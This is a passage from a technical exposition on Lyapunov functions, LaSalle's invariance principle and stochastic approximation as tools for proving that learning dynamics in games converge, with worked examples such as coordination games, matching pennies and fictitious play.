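The first term is the gap between the game's potential and its maximum, and the second is the energy stored in the discrepancy between the current and the smoothed state. Drivers see an advantage of $p_1-p_2=(1-2s)-2k(s-r)$ for the northern road, and differentiating $L$ gives

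$$\dot L=-\dot s\,(p_1-p_2)-2k\lambda(s-r)^2.$$

The learning rule matters in this formula only through the sign of the first term, which cannot be positive if drivers move towards the road that looks better. At $s=0.8$, $r=0.6$ and $k=\lambda=1$, for instance, $L=0.13$, and under the Smith dynamic it falls at a rate of 0.88. The function also implies that if the record is accurate at the start, the split of drivers never becomes more uneven than it was then, even before play settles.

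In general the second term is a Bregman divergence, the vertical gap between a convex function and its tangent at $q$. Jeng and Martins prove that the set of equilibria, together with accurate records, is globally asymptotically stable for every rule that moves at an acute angle to payoffs and is stationary exactly at best replies. The replicator rule alone does not qualify, because under it nobody adopts an unused strategy. Mixing in a little of the Smith rule is enough to make it qualify.

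The theorem assumes that the game has a concave potential and that the anticipating term comes from a strictly concave function. In the simple version above, the potential and this function are the same up to the factor $k$, so the potential must be strictly concave and there is only one equilibrium. The theorem covers a continuum of equilibria, such as the one in the four-route traffic example, only if the anticipating term comes from a different function. If the potential is not concave, every solution still converges to the set of equilibria, but that set need not be stable.

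In *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) add a second term to each strategy's score in the replicator dynamic. In the standard version, the score is the sum of the strategy's past payoffs. The added term also depends on past payoffs and can give extra weight to recent ones. In one of their examples, it is the sum of two exponentially fading totals of past payoffs, one fading twice as fast as the other.

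Their Lyapunov function adds the energy stored in this term to an energy in the scores. A contractive game does not increase this total, and the added term reduces it whenever the term is active. They prove that an isolated equilibrium that uses every strategy is then locally asymptotically stable. In equal-stakes Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the standard replicator dynamic cycles forever, play that starts near the uniform mixture now spirals into it.

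The calculation uses a linear approximation at the equilibrium, so it gives no bound on how far away play may start and still converge. The global result covers only strictly contractive games with a symmetric payoff matrix, which excludes Rock-Paper-Scissors. Both results concern a single equilibrium. Replacing the sum of payoffs with a total that discounts older payoffs makes convergence exponential but changes the limit, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

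The proofs in these last two papers end with LaSalle's invariance principle, because it is not always obvious that the energy strictly decreases at every state outside the target.

### Every attractor has a Lyapunov function

All these constructions depend on special structure, so one may ask whether a stable set can lack a Lyapunov function altogether. It cannot. For any attractor $A$, Benaïm and colleagues give the formula

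$$V(x)=\max\big\{\,d(y,A)\,g(t)\;:\;t\ge0,\;y\in\Phi_t(x)\big\},$$

where $d(y,A)$ is the distance to $A$, $\Phi_t(x)$ is the set of states that solutions from $x$ can reach at time $t$, and $g$ is any continuous, strictly increasing function that stays between two positive constants. So $V(x)$ is the greatest distance from $A$ that any solution from $x$ will ever have, with later distances weighted slightly more. It is zero on $A$, because no solution leaves an attractor. It falls along solutions for a simple reason. Whatever a solution can reach from a later state $z$ after time $t$, it could also reach from the earlier state $x$, but only after a longer time and hence with a larger weight.

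For the motion $-\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ and $g(t)=(1+2t)/(1+t)$, the formula gives $V(x)=|x|$ near zero. In general, $V$ may have jumps and so satisfy only a weaker form of continuity, but this is enough for a version of the theorem in which $\Lambda$ contains an attractor.

The formula gives no practical way to find a Lyapunov function. Computing $V(x)$ requires knowing $A$ and every solution from $x$ for all future time, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. The formula also assumes that $A$ is an attractor, so it cannot help prove that $A$ is one. The result does show that every attractor has a Lyapunov function, so if a search fails, either the set is not an attractor or the search missed the function. Even when a Lyapunov function exists, it may be hard to compute.

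## LaSalle's invariance principle

The theorem for sets in the previous section needs a function that falls at every state outside the target. Often an obvious choice, such as an energy or a squared distance, never rises but is momentarily constant at some of these states. LaSalle's invariance principle covers this case. A path can converge only to states where it could stay forever while the function remains constant, so it is enough to identify those states.

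### Statement and proof

Suppose the equation $\dot x=f(x)$ has exactly one solution through each state, and let $V$ be a continuously differentiable function. Write $\dot V(x)=\nabla V(x)^{\top}f(x)$ for the rate at which $V$ changes as a path passes through $x$. Suppose a path stays in a compact set $G$, and $\dot V\le0$ throughout $G$. Let $E$ be the set of states in $G$ where $\dot V=0$, and let $M$ be the largest invariant set inside $E$. Then the distance from the path to $M$ goes to zero. The function $V$ need not be positive, and its value on $M$ need not be known.

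Evgenii Barbashin and Nikolai Krasovskii published a special case of the principle in the Soviet Union in 1952, and Krasovskii published the general theorem in 1959. Joseph LaSalle found it independently and published it in 1960. His independent discovery is less surprising given a remark by Logemann and Ryan (2007), in *Stability and Asymptotic Behaviour of Nonlinear Systems*, that Western scientists began to use Lyapunov's work only at the end of the 1950s, when it was already a major tool in the Soviet Union.

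The proof starts with the limit set $\Omega$ of the path. It is nonempty because every sequence in the compact set $G$ has a convergent subsequence, and compact because it is closed and lies in $G$. The path approaches $\Omega$. If it were at least some distance $\varepsilon$ from $\Omega$ at arbitrarily late times, those positions would have a limit point outside $\Omega$, which is impossible. The set $\Omega$ is also connected. If it consisted of two separate closed pieces, the path would cross the gap between them again and again, and its positions in the middle of the gap would have a limit point there, also outside $\Omega$.

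$V$ never increases along the path, and it is bounded below because it is continuous on a compact set, so $V(x(t))$ converges to some number $\ell$. Each point $z$ of $\Omega$ is the limit of positions $x(t_n)$ at times $t_n$ that go to infinity, so $V(z)=\ell$ by continuity, and $V$ is constant on $\Omega$.

Next, $\Omega$ is invariant. Solutions that start close together stay close over any bounded period. Since $x(t_n)$ converges to $z$, the state $x(t_n+s)$ converges to the state of the solution through $z$ at time $s$, which is therefore also a limit point of the path. This also holds for negative $s$, because $t_n+s$ still goes to infinity, so the whole solution through $z$ lies in $\Omega$. Since $V$ equals $\ell$ along this solution, $\dot V(z)=0$. Thus $\Omega$ is an invariant subset of $E$ and lies in $M$.

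Logemann and Ryan argue differently. The total fall of $V$ along the path is finite, so the integral of $\dot V$ over all future time is finite. By a lemma that Barbălat published in 1959, a uniformly continuous function of time with a finite integral tends to zero, so $\dot V$ tends to zero along the path. The same argument works without $V$. If a continuous function $g$ of the state has a finite integral along a bounded path, the path approaches the largest invariant set on which $g=0$.

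Because $\Omega$ is connected, a path must converge to a single point when $M$ consists of isolated points. For example, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, study a tilt estimator for a humanoid robot. The estimator's error has two rest points, one with the correct tilt and one with an estimate that is upside down. They use a computer-checked version of LaSalle's principle by Rouhling and Cohen to show that the error always converges to one of the two, though determining which one requires a further argument.

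The principle also holds in discrete time, for $x_{n+1}=T(x_n)$ with a continuous map $T$, as Mei and Bullo (2017) show in detail in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*. In discrete time, the limit set can be disconnected. For example, under $T(x)=-x$, the trajectory starting at 1 has the limit set $\{1,-1\}$, although $|x|$ never increases.

### A saddle with friction

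Let one player choose a number $x$ to minimise $\tfrac12x^2+xy$, and let the other choose $y$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is the origin. If both players move along their gradients,

$$\dot x=-x-y,\qquad \dot y=x.$$

For $V=\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, the terms in $xy$ cancel and $\dot V=-x^2$. This is zero on the line $x=0$, so $V$ does not satisfy the conditions of the theorem for sets. But on that line $\dot x=-y$, so a path leaves it at once unless $y=0$, and the largest invariant subset of the line is the origin. All paths stay bounded because $V$ never increases, so by LaSalle's principle they converge to the origin.

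A path that starts at $(0,1)$ shows what happens on the line:

| Time | $x$ | $y$ | $V$ | $\dot V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | −0.377 | 0.896 | 0.472 | −0.142 |
| 1 | −0.534 | 0.660 | 0.360 | −0.285 |
| 2 | −0.419 | 0.151 | 0.099 | −0.176 |
| 3.63 | 0.000 | −0.163 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

$V$ stops decreasing for an instant each time the path crosses the line, then decreases again. The function $W=x^2+xy+\tfrac32y^2$ has no such stops, since $\dot W=-(x^2+y^2)$. But finding $W$ requires solving a system of equations, whereas $V$ is the obvious first function to try.

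With a second maximising variable, the same calculation gives a continuum of equilibria. For $\tfrac12x^2+x(y_1+y_2)$ the equilibria form the line $x=0$, $y_1+y_2=0$. Again $\dot V=-x^2$, and a path can remain at $x=0$ only if $y_1+y_2=0$, so $M$ is this line, and by the invariance principle every path converges to it. The value of $y_1-y_2$ determines the limit point, since it stays constant when both variables move at speed $x$. For example, a path that starts at $x=0$, $y_1=1$, $y_2=0$ converges to $x=0$, $y_1=\tfrac12$, $y_2=-\tfrac12$.

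### The version for differential inclusions

For $\dot x\in F(x)$, let $\dot V_F(x)$ be the largest rate of change of $V$ over the velocities in $F(x)$. Ryan extended LaSalle's method to differential inclusions in 1998. In Logemann and Ryan's version, if a solution stays in a compact set $G$ and $\dot V_F\le0$ on $G$, then the solution approaches the largest weakly invariant set on which $\dot V_F=0$. A set is weakly invariant if from each of its points at least one solution stays in the set for all later times.

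Only one step of the proof changes. The pieces of the path that start at $x(t_n)$ need not converge, since there may be many solutions through $z$. Because the graph is closed, some subsequence still converges to a solution through $z$ that lies in $\Omega$, but the argument does not show that the other solutions through $z$ stay in $\Omega$.

This weakens the method in two ways. First, to exclude a state one must show that every solution through it leaves $E$, whereas under an ordinary equation only one solution passes through each state. Second, the set that remains may contain states that play can leave at any moment, such as the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game.

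In Logemann and Ryan's example, a mass on a spring with dry friction has a segment of rest points. With a spring force of $-y$ and friction of size 1 against the direction of motion, the equation is $\ddot y=-y-\operatorname{sgn}(\dot y)$, with the jump of $\operatorname{sgn}$ at 0 filled in. The energy $V=\tfrac12(y^2+\dot y^2)$ falls at the rate $|\dot y|$, which is zero whenever the mass is momentarily at rest. Friction can hold the mass at any $y$ between $-1$ and 1, but at $y=3$, for example, it cannot, and the mass moves off. So every path approaches the segment of rest positions from $-1$ to 1. A mass released at 4.5 swings to $-2.5$ and then stops at 0.5. Released at 4.2, it stops at 0.2.

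In games, $V$ often has kinks. In matching pennies, for example, the sum of possible gains is $V=|2p-1|+|2q-1|$, which has a kink wherever $p=0.5$ or $q=0.5$. The path tabulated earlier passes through the state $p=0.5$, $q=0.3$. There the row player moves with $\dot p=-0.5$, while the column player is indifferent, so $\dot q$ may lie anywhere between $-0.3$ and $0.7$. The gradient of $V$ is $(2,-2)$ for $p$ just above $0.5$ and $(-2,-2)$ for $p$ just below. If we allow any of these gradients to be combined with any of these velocities, $V$ could rise at a rate of up to 1.6, although it actually falls at a rate of 0.4.

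Bacciotti and Ceragioli (1999), in *Stability and stabilization of discontinuous systems and nonsmooth Lyapunov functions*, treat functions of this kind for differential inclusions. Their derivative uses only velocities for which all averages of nearby gradients give the same rate of change. At the kink in matching pennies no velocity qualifies, because $\dot p$ is not zero and the two gradients give different rates of change. The rate there does not matter, since a solution crosses such a state in an instant. An older derivative by Paden and Sastry gives the single value $-0.4$ at this state.

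Kamalapurkar, Dixon and Teel (2017), in *On reduction of differential inclusions and Lyapunov stability*, point out that Bacciotti and Ceragioli's derivative never contains more values than Paden and Sastry's and sometimes contains fewer, so one can prove stability with it in more cases. They also use functions unrelated to $V$ to discard velocities that no solution can follow for any length of time. The smaller inclusion has the same solutions.

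Other refinements help when $M$ is too large to be informative. Cherukuri and Cortés (2014), in *Initialization-free distributed coordination for economic dispatch under varying loads and generator commitment*, study power stations that must jointly meet a given demand at the lowest cost. Their rule closes the gap between demand and supply while shifting production towards cheaper stations. The gap shrinks along every path, but applying LaSalle's principle to it shows only that supply comes to meet demand, because the gap stays at zero from any allocation that meets demand. Total cost cannot serve as $V$, since it must rise if the stations start by producing too little. Total cost does fall once supply equals demand, and the paper's refined principle uses first the gap and then the cost to prove convergence to the cheapest allocations.

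For ordinary differential equations, locating the limit set in this way goes back to Arsie and Ebenbauer's *Refining LaSalle's invariance principle*. If the limit set is known to lie in a closed set $S$, a second function needs to fall only on $S$. The limit set then lies in one connected component of the states in $S$ where that function stops changing. *Locating Theorems of Differential Inclusions Governed by Maximally Monotone Operators* (Dao, Saoud and Théra, 2022) extends this result to a class of differential inclusions that covers electrical circuits with diodes, and allows functions that jump.

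### Potential games under the best-response dynamic

Let all players in a finite game receive the same payoff $U(x)$. In any other potential game, the potential $\Phi$ can take the place of $U$. Under the best-response dynamic player $i$ moves with $\dot x_i=b_i-x_i$, where $b_i$ is a best reply. Since $U$ is linear in each player's own mixture,

$$\dot U=\sum_i\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}\cdot(b_i-x_i)=\sum_i\big(U(b_i;x_{-i})-U(x)\big).$$

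Each term is the gain one player could get by switching alone, so none is negative. Ties do not matter, because all best replies earn the same payoff. The common payoff therefore never falls, and it stops rising only at Nash equilibria, where no player can gain.

With $V=-U$, $E$ is the set of equilibria. The players may stay at any equilibrium, so $M=E$. The limit set of every solution is therefore a connected set of equilibria on which $U$ is constant, as Benaïm and colleagues prove. Their theorem also covers games in which players choose from compact convex sets and $U$ is concave in each player's choice. In these games, $\dot U$ is at least the sum of gains.

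In the two-player coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, the common payoff is $U=2pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second players play the first action. At $p=0.2$, $q=0.6$, $U=0.56$. The first player could gain 0.64 by playing the first action and the second player 0.24 by playing the second, so $U$ rises at a rate equal to their sum, 0.88. At time 0.18, $p$ reaches $\tfrac13$ and $U$ reaches 0.67. After that, the first action is best for both players, and play goes to $(1,1)$, where $U=2$.

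A path that starts at $p=0.2$, $q=0.4$ reaches the mixed equilibrium $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ exactly, also at time 0.18. Whether it then stays or leaves, $U$ never falls, and the path converges to one of the three equilibria.

When the equilibria form a continuum, the limit set can contain more than one point. If both players in the entry game received the entrant's payoff, every state without entry in which the incumbent fights with probability at least $\tfrac12$ would be an equilibrium with $U=0$. The incumbent would be indifferent at these states, so the fight probability could oscillate between 0.6 and 0.9 forever, and the limit set would be that interval.

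The formula for $\dot U$ also limits how long players can stay far from equilibrium. The sum of gains, integrated over time, equals the total rise in $U$, which cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest values of $U$. In the coordination game this difference is 2, so the sum of gains averages at most 0.02 over 100 units of time.

Benaïm and colleagues use the continuous-time result, together with tools from the next section, to prove that fictitious play converges in these games too.

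### Cooperation in Smale's prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both follow Smale's rule. Under this rule, a player cooperates when ahead in average payoff and defects when more than $\delta$ behind. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the players' average payoffs in the continuous-time version.

A player who is ahead cannot outearn the opponent, so the gap between the average payoffs shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. The function $V=(x_1-x_2)^2$ therefore satisfies $\dot V\le-2V$, and the averages approach the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, which runs from mutual defection at $(1,1)$ to mutual cooperation at $(3,3)$.

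$V$ is zero on the whole diagonal, so it does not separate cooperation from defection. The invariance principle does if one player's probability of cooperating varies continuously with the averages. Suppose this holds for the first player. The probability is 1 whenever $x_1>x_2$, so by continuity it is also 1 on the diagonal. If the second player defects with probability $s$, the players' payoffs on the diagonal are $3-3s$ and $3+2s$ respectively. A path can remain on the diagonal only if these are equal, which means $s=0$. Both averages then follow $\dot x=3-x$.

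Every solution of this equation moves towards 3, so a solution that starts on the diagonal stays on it. But a path that is at 2 now was at 1 about 0.69 units of time ago, and before that it was below 1, where no equal pair of average payoffs is possible. The same is true of every starting value below 3. Only a path at 3 can have been on the diagonal for its entire past, so $(3,3)$ is the only invariant set. This argument needs limit sets to be invariant in both directions, which Benaïm and colleagues prove for inclusions and which does not follow from weak invariance alone.

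For example, let $\delta=1$ and let the averages start at $(4,1)$. The first player cooperates and the second defects, so the payoffs are 0 and 5, and after 0.29 units of time the averages are $(3,2)$. From there, let the second player's probability of cooperating rise linearly as the gap between the averages closes. Three units of time later, both averages are 2.97.

The conclusion fails without continuity. If both players cooperate when ahead, defect when behind by any amount and have no fixed behaviour when level, then on the diagonal the inclusion allows every possible payoff pair. The averages can therefore stay at any point of the diagonal, including mutual defection.

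### Motions that conserve the function

If we remove the term $\tfrac12x^2$ from the saddle, the objective is $xy$ and the equations are $\dot x=-y$, $\dot y=x$. Now $\dot V=0$ everywhere. Each path circles the origin and is its own limit set. LaSalle's principle still holds, but $E$ and $M$ both contain every state.

The replicator dynamic behaves in the same way in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, one in which every action has positive probability. Let $A$ hold the row player's payoffs, and let $(x^*,y^*)$ be the interior equilibrium. Consider the weighted sum of logarithms

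$$H=-\sum_a x_a^*\ln x_a-\sum_b y_b^*\ln y_b.$$

Inserting the replicator equations gives

$$\dot H=x^{\top}Ay^*-x^{*\top}Ay.$$

Every row earns the value $v$ of the game against $y^*$, and every column gives the row player $v$ against $x^*$, so $\dot H=v-v=0$. In matching pennies, $H$ is constant exactly when $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ is constant. A path that starts at $p=0.8$, $q=0.6$ keeps this product at 0.0384, and both probabilities swing between 0.19 and 0.81 forever. From the same state, the best-response dynamic spirals into the equilibrium.

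In larger games, a path that conserves $H$ need not form a closed loop. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) studies the continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader rules, which include the replicator dynamic, in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. It shows that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The two players may use different rules from this family, and the result extends to networks of players who meet in pairs, provided the network as a whole is zero-sum.

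The proof combines conservation of $H$ with the volume preservation that Flokas and colleagues rely on. If we describe the state by the differences between the actions' accumulated payoffs, a path that conserves $H$ stays in a bounded region. The images of a small ball of starting points after equal intervals of time all have the same volume and lie in a region of finite volume, so two of them must overlap. Running time backwards from this overlap shows that the ball overlaps one of its own later images, so some of its points return to it. Poincaré's recurrence theorem extends this to almost all points and to infinitely many returns.

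The theorem is correct, but its scope is narrow because it applies only to continuous time. In discrete steps of size $\eta$, the paths of the game $xy$ leave their circles, because every step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by $1+\eta^2$. The theorem also does not cover rules with additional memory, such as the higher-order replicator dynamic that spirals into the equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors.

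The time averages do converge. The growth rate of an action's share is its payoff minus the player's current payoff. Since $H$ is constant, every share stays away from zero, so its average growth rate tends to zero. In the limit, all of a player's actions therefore earn the same payoff against the opponent's average mixture, so the average mixtures form an equilibrium.

If no equilibrium uses every action, $H$ can fall, and the principle becomes informative again. In the zero-sum game with rows T, M and B, take the equilibrium in which the row player plays T and the column player mixes evenly. Then $\dot H=-(m+b)$, where $m$ and $b$ are the shares of M and B. If every action is used at the start, play approaches the edge where the row player plays only T. Every state on this edge is a rest point, but only those where the probability $\ell$ of L lies between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ are equilibria.

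Two more steps rule out the others. Since $H$ is bounded below, the integral of $m+b$ over time is finite, and $\ell$ changes no faster than $m+b$, so $\ell$ converges. If its limit were above $\tfrac34$, M would eventually earn more than T and its share would grow relative to T's, which contradicts T's share tending to one. A limit below $\tfrac14$ is impossible for the same reason, with B in place of M.

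### Stability, speed and changing laws

LaSalle's principle gives the limit of each path but does not prove stability. In the coordination game, it shows that paths converge to the set of all three equilibria, which is not Lyapunov stable. One can often prove stability with the same function. Logemann and Ryan show that a rest point is asymptotically stable if $V$ is also zero at the point and positive at all other nearby states, and the largest invariant set where $\dot V=0$ contains only that point. For potential games under the best-response dynamic, a component of equilibria is asymptotically stable if $U$ is larger on it than at all nearby states outside it. This condition holds for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ but not for the mixed equilibrium.

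The principle also gives no rate of convergence. If we replace $\tfrac12x^2$ in the saddle by $\tfrac12\varepsilon x^2$, then $\dot V=-\varepsilon x^2$, and the same proof shows convergence for every $\varepsilon>0$. But with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the distance to the origin takes about 139 units of time to halve, and the path circles the origin 22 times in that period. Rates come from stronger information, such as an inequality $\dot V\le-BV$, the function $W$ above, or the bound on accumulated gains in potential games.

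The principle requires the path to be bounded. If $x$ moves to the right at speed 1, the function $e^{-x}$ always decreases, but the path approaches no invariant set. In games the path is usually bounded because the mixed strategies form a compact set. The requirement matters for learning rules described through accumulated payoffs, which can grow without limit while the strategies converge.

Finally, the law of motion must not change with time. Under $\dot x=-e^{-t}x$, the function $x^2$ always decreases away from 0, yet a path that starts at 1 at time 0 converges to $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ because the motion slows too quickly. The proof fails at the step showing that the limit set is invariant, because that step requires the same law to apply at all times.

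A weaker result holds when the law of motion depends on time. Logemann and Ryan give a version of a 1968 theorem by LaSalle in which $V$ falls at least at a rate $w(x)\ge0$ that does not depend on time. Under mild conditions on the law of motion, $w=0$ at every limit point of the path. But the limit points need not lie in the largest invariant subset of the set where $w=0$. Suppose the interaction in the saddle fades over time, so that $\dot x=-x-e^{-t}y$ and $\dot y=e^{-t}x$. Then $\dot V=-x^2$ as before, and $x$ tends to zero. But on the path from $(0,1)$, $y$ never falls below 0.75, so the path does not converge to the origin.

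Balan (2008), in *An Extension of Barbashin–Krasovskii–LaSalle Theorem to a Class of Nonautonomous Systems*, recovers more of the invariance principle for laws that are constant in time on the set where $\dot V=0$ but vary with time elsewhere. This does not cover the fading saddle, whose motion on the line $x=0$ depends on time. Some time-varying laws become constant after a change of time variable. For example, continuous-time fictitious play becomes the best-response dynamic in logarithmic time.

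## From continuous motion to step-by-step learning

Continuous-time fictitious play follows the best-response dynamic once we measure time logarithmically. Actual players, however, act in separate rounds, so their state moves in jumps, which may include random errors. Stochastic approximation theory compares such a process with a continuous motion. Most conclusions of the Lyapunov method carry over to this process, but LaSalle's argument needs an extra condition when the equilibria form a continuum. Convergence can also become much slower.

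### How many rounds make a unit of time

In fictitious play the state $x_n$ records how often each player has chosen each action in the first $n$ rounds. Let $a_{n+1}$ be the pure state that corresponds to the actions in round $n+1$. This round changes the frequencies by

$$x_{n+1}-x_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\big(a_{n+1}-x_n\big).$$

Since $a_{n+1}$ is a best reply to $x_n$, the change from $x_n$ to $x_{n+1}$ is $1/(n+1)$ times a velocity that the best-response dynamic allows at $x_n$. Round $n+1$ therefore moves the state about as far as the dynamic would in $1/(n+1)$ units of time. The sum $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$ grows like $\log n$, so the first thousand rounds correspond to about 7 units of time and the first million to about 14. The total number of rounds grows by a factor of about $e\approx2.7$ for each further unit.

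Benaïm and colleagues treat any process of the form

$$x_{n+1}-x_n\in\gamma_{n+1}\big(F(x_n)+U_{n+1}\big)$$

that stays in a bounded region, where $\gamma_n$ is the size of the step and $U_n$ is noise. The steps must shrink to zero but add up to infinity, since otherwise the process could stop halfway, like the path under $\dot x=-e^{-t}x$. Given everything that has happened before, the noise must have mean zero. It is then enough that the noise has bounded variance and $\sum\gamma_n^2$ is finite, or that the noise itself is bounded and $\gamma_n$ shrinks faster than $1/\log n$. Steps of $1/n$ meet both requirements, and steps of $1/\sqrt n$ meet only the one for bounded noise.

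Under these conditions the noise averages out. With steps of $1/n$, one unit of time after round $n$ covers the rounds from $n$ to about $2.7n$, and the accumulated error is the sum of $U_k/k$ over those rounds. If each $U_k$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has standard deviation about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, or $0.008\,\sigma$ after 10,000 rounds.

To compare the process with the inclusion, we place $x_n$ at time $\gamma_1+\dots+\gamma_n$ and join successive points by straight lines. With probability one, over any window of fixed length $T$, the distance from this path to the nearest solution of $\dot x\in F(x)$ goes to zero as the window moves to later times. The nearest solution may change from window to window, so no single solution has to stay close to the path forever.

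Because the theorem covers many step sizes, players need not weigh all rounds equally. With steps of $1/\sqrt n$, which give recent rounds more weight, 10,000 rounds correspond to about 200 units of time, instead of 9 under equal weighting. *On Robustness Properties in Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2015) shows that, in games where all players have the same payoff function, fictitious play still converges to the set of equilibria if players give more weight to recent rounds. It also converges if their replies are slightly worse than the best, provided the shortfall in payoff tends to zero. The paper extends both results to a version for large games in which players track only the average behaviour of each group of similar players.

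### Long drifts and small jumps

The process can keep visiting states to which no exact solution would return. In the earlier example, a point moves round a circle at speed $\dot\theta=1-\cos\theta$ and always comes to rest at $\theta=0$. If its speed has an added forward error of $1/t$, the error shrinks to zero but still carries the point past $\theta=0$ on every lap. A lap that starts around time $t$ lasts about $4.4\sqrt t$, so the laps become longer, but the point never stops circling. The limit set is therefore the whole circle, although every exact solution converges to one point.

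Chain transitivity describes the limit sets that such errors make possible. For $\varepsilon>0$ and $T>0$, a chain from $x$ to $y$ is a finite sequence of solution pieces, each lasting longer than $T$. The first piece starts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, each later piece starts within $\varepsilon$ of the end of the one before, and the last ends within $\varepsilon$ of $y$. A compact set is internally chain transitive if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $T$, a chain inside the set leads from each of its points to every point in the set, including the starting point. A state is chain recurrent if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $T$, a chain leads from it back to itself.

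Suppose a boat has no engine and must drift for at least an hour at a time. Between drifts, the crew may make one paddle stroke of at most a centimetre. On a still pond, they can reach any point given enough time. In a whirlpool with closed currents, they can also reach any point, by moving in or out a centimetre per lap. On a river, they can never return upstream, because an hour's drift carries them much farther down than a stroke can move them back up. In game dynamics, a connected set of equilibria is like the pond, and the loops of the replicator dynamic in Rock-Paper-Scissors are like the whirlpool.

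The limit set theorem of Benaïm and colleagues connects this notion with learning. If a bounded path shadows a differential inclusion in the sense above, its limit set is internally chain transitive. To prove this, we take two limit points $x$ and $y$. The path comes close to both at arbitrarily late times, so we can cut a late stretch of it from near $x$ to near $y$ into pieces longer than $T$ and replace each piece with the solution it shadows. The small gaps between consecutive solutions are the jumps of the chain. A compactness argument then shows that the solutions can be chosen inside the limit set.

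An internally chain transitive set is invariant. It also contains no smaller attractor for the motion inside it, since a chain could never leave that attractor. So if the limit set of the process contains a state from the basin of an attractor $A$, it lies entirely in $A$. The continuous-time results on Blackwell's target sets and on Smale's rule therefore carry over to play in rounds, with probability one.

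If there are several attractors, the theorem does not determine which one the process approaches. Faure and Roth (2018), in *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems*, show that the process converges to a particular attractor with positive probability if the noise is bounded, the steps shrink fast enough, and the process has a positive probability of coming near some fixed state in that attractor's basin at arbitrarily late times.

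### Conley's theorem

Charles Conley proved in 1978 that every continuous motion on a compact space, if each state has a single path, has a continuous Lyapunov function that falls along every path outside the chain recurrent set. Within that set, the function is constant on each group of states that chains connect in both directions. In equal-stakes Rock-Paper-Scissors under the replicator dynamic, chains connect all states, so Conley's function is constant on the whole triangle.

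Teel, Goebel and Sanfelice, in *Stochastic approximations of differential inclusions*, use a related result for inclusions with a global attractor, one whose basin is the whole space. Such an attractor often contains a finite ordered list of compact invariant sets such that play elsewhere in the attractor moves only from later sets to earlier ones. For each list there is a smooth function that is constant on each set and falls along play everywhere else. The chain recurrent states are those that, for every such list, belong to one of its sets.

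Teel and colleagues apply these functions to the step-by-step process without comparing it with any solution. In each round, the expected value of the function falls by the step size times the rate of decrease, up to an error proportional to $\gamma_n^2$. If $\sum\gamma_n^2$ is finite, the total error is finite, so the process cannot keep spending time where the rate of decrease is large. It therefore converges to the chain recurrent part of the attractor. This proof covers steps of $1/n$ but not of $1/\sqrt n$.

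### Errors that climb the Lyapunov function

LaSalle's argument relies on $V$ never rising along the path. Small errors can raise it, and on a continuum of equilibria the dynamics do not correct them. Consider a point on a circle that stays still anywhere on the upper half, $0\le\theta\le\pi$, and moves forward with $\dot\theta=-\sin\theta$ on the lower half. Let $V=\tfrac12(1-\cos\theta)$. On the lower half $V$ falls along every path, from 1 near $\theta=\pi$ to 0 at $\theta=2\pi$, where the upper half begins. By LaSalle's principle, every exact solution converges to the upper half.

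With the forward error $1/t$ added again, the point moves slowly along the upper half from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=\pi$, driven only by the error, while $V$ rises from 0 to 1. $V$ then falls back to 0 on the lower half. Each crossing of the upper half multiplies the elapsed time by $e^{\pi}\approx23$, but the point keeps circling forever. The limit set is therefore the whole circle, including states that are not rest points.

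Benaïm and colleagues exclude this behaviour with a condition on the values of $V$. Suppose $V$ is continuous, decreases along every solution that starts outside a set $\Lambda$, and never increases along solutions that start in $\Lambda$. If the values that $V$ takes on $\Lambda$ contain no interval, then every internally chain transitive set lies in $\Lambda$, and $V$ is constant on each such set. By the limit set theorem, the process then converges to $\Lambda$.

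To see why, let $L$ be an internally chain transitive set and $v$ the lowest value of $V$ on it. If the values of $V$ on $\Lambda$ contain no interval, there are levels $c > v$, arbitrarily close to $v$, that $V$ does not take on $\Lambda$. $V$ strictly falls at such a level, so after time $T$ every solution in $L$ that started at or below $c$ is below $c$ by at least a fixed margin. Jumps that change $V$ by less than this margin cannot bring a chain back above $c$. Since chains lead from a point where $V = v$ to every other point of $L$, all of $L$ lies at or below $c$. Letting $c$ decrease to $v$ shows that $V$ equals $v$ throughout $L$. Since $L$ is invariant and $V$ is constant on it, $L$ lies in $\Lambda$.

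Sard's theorem often makes the condition easy to check. If a function is smooth enough, the set of its values at critical points, where its gradient is zero, has total length zero and so cannot contain an interval. The condition therefore holds if $V$ is smooth enough and $\Lambda$ consists of critical points. This argument does not apply to the circle example because $\Lambda$ is the whole upper half, while the only critical points of $V$, though it is smooth, are $\theta=0$ and $\theta=\pi$.

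### Coordination and potential games

In the two-player coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, invariance alone does not determine the limit of fictitious play. The global attractor of the best-response dynamic consists of the three equilibria $(0,0)$, $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ and $(1,1)$ and the two line segments joining the mixed equilibrium to the pure ones. It contains $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ because a solution can stay at the mixed equilibrium for any length of time before moving towards $(1,1)$. But a solution that passes through $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ raises the common payoff from 0.75 to 1.37 within one unit of time, and small jumps cannot undo this increase. The only internally chain transitive sets are therefore the three equilibria, and every fictitious play process converges to one of them.

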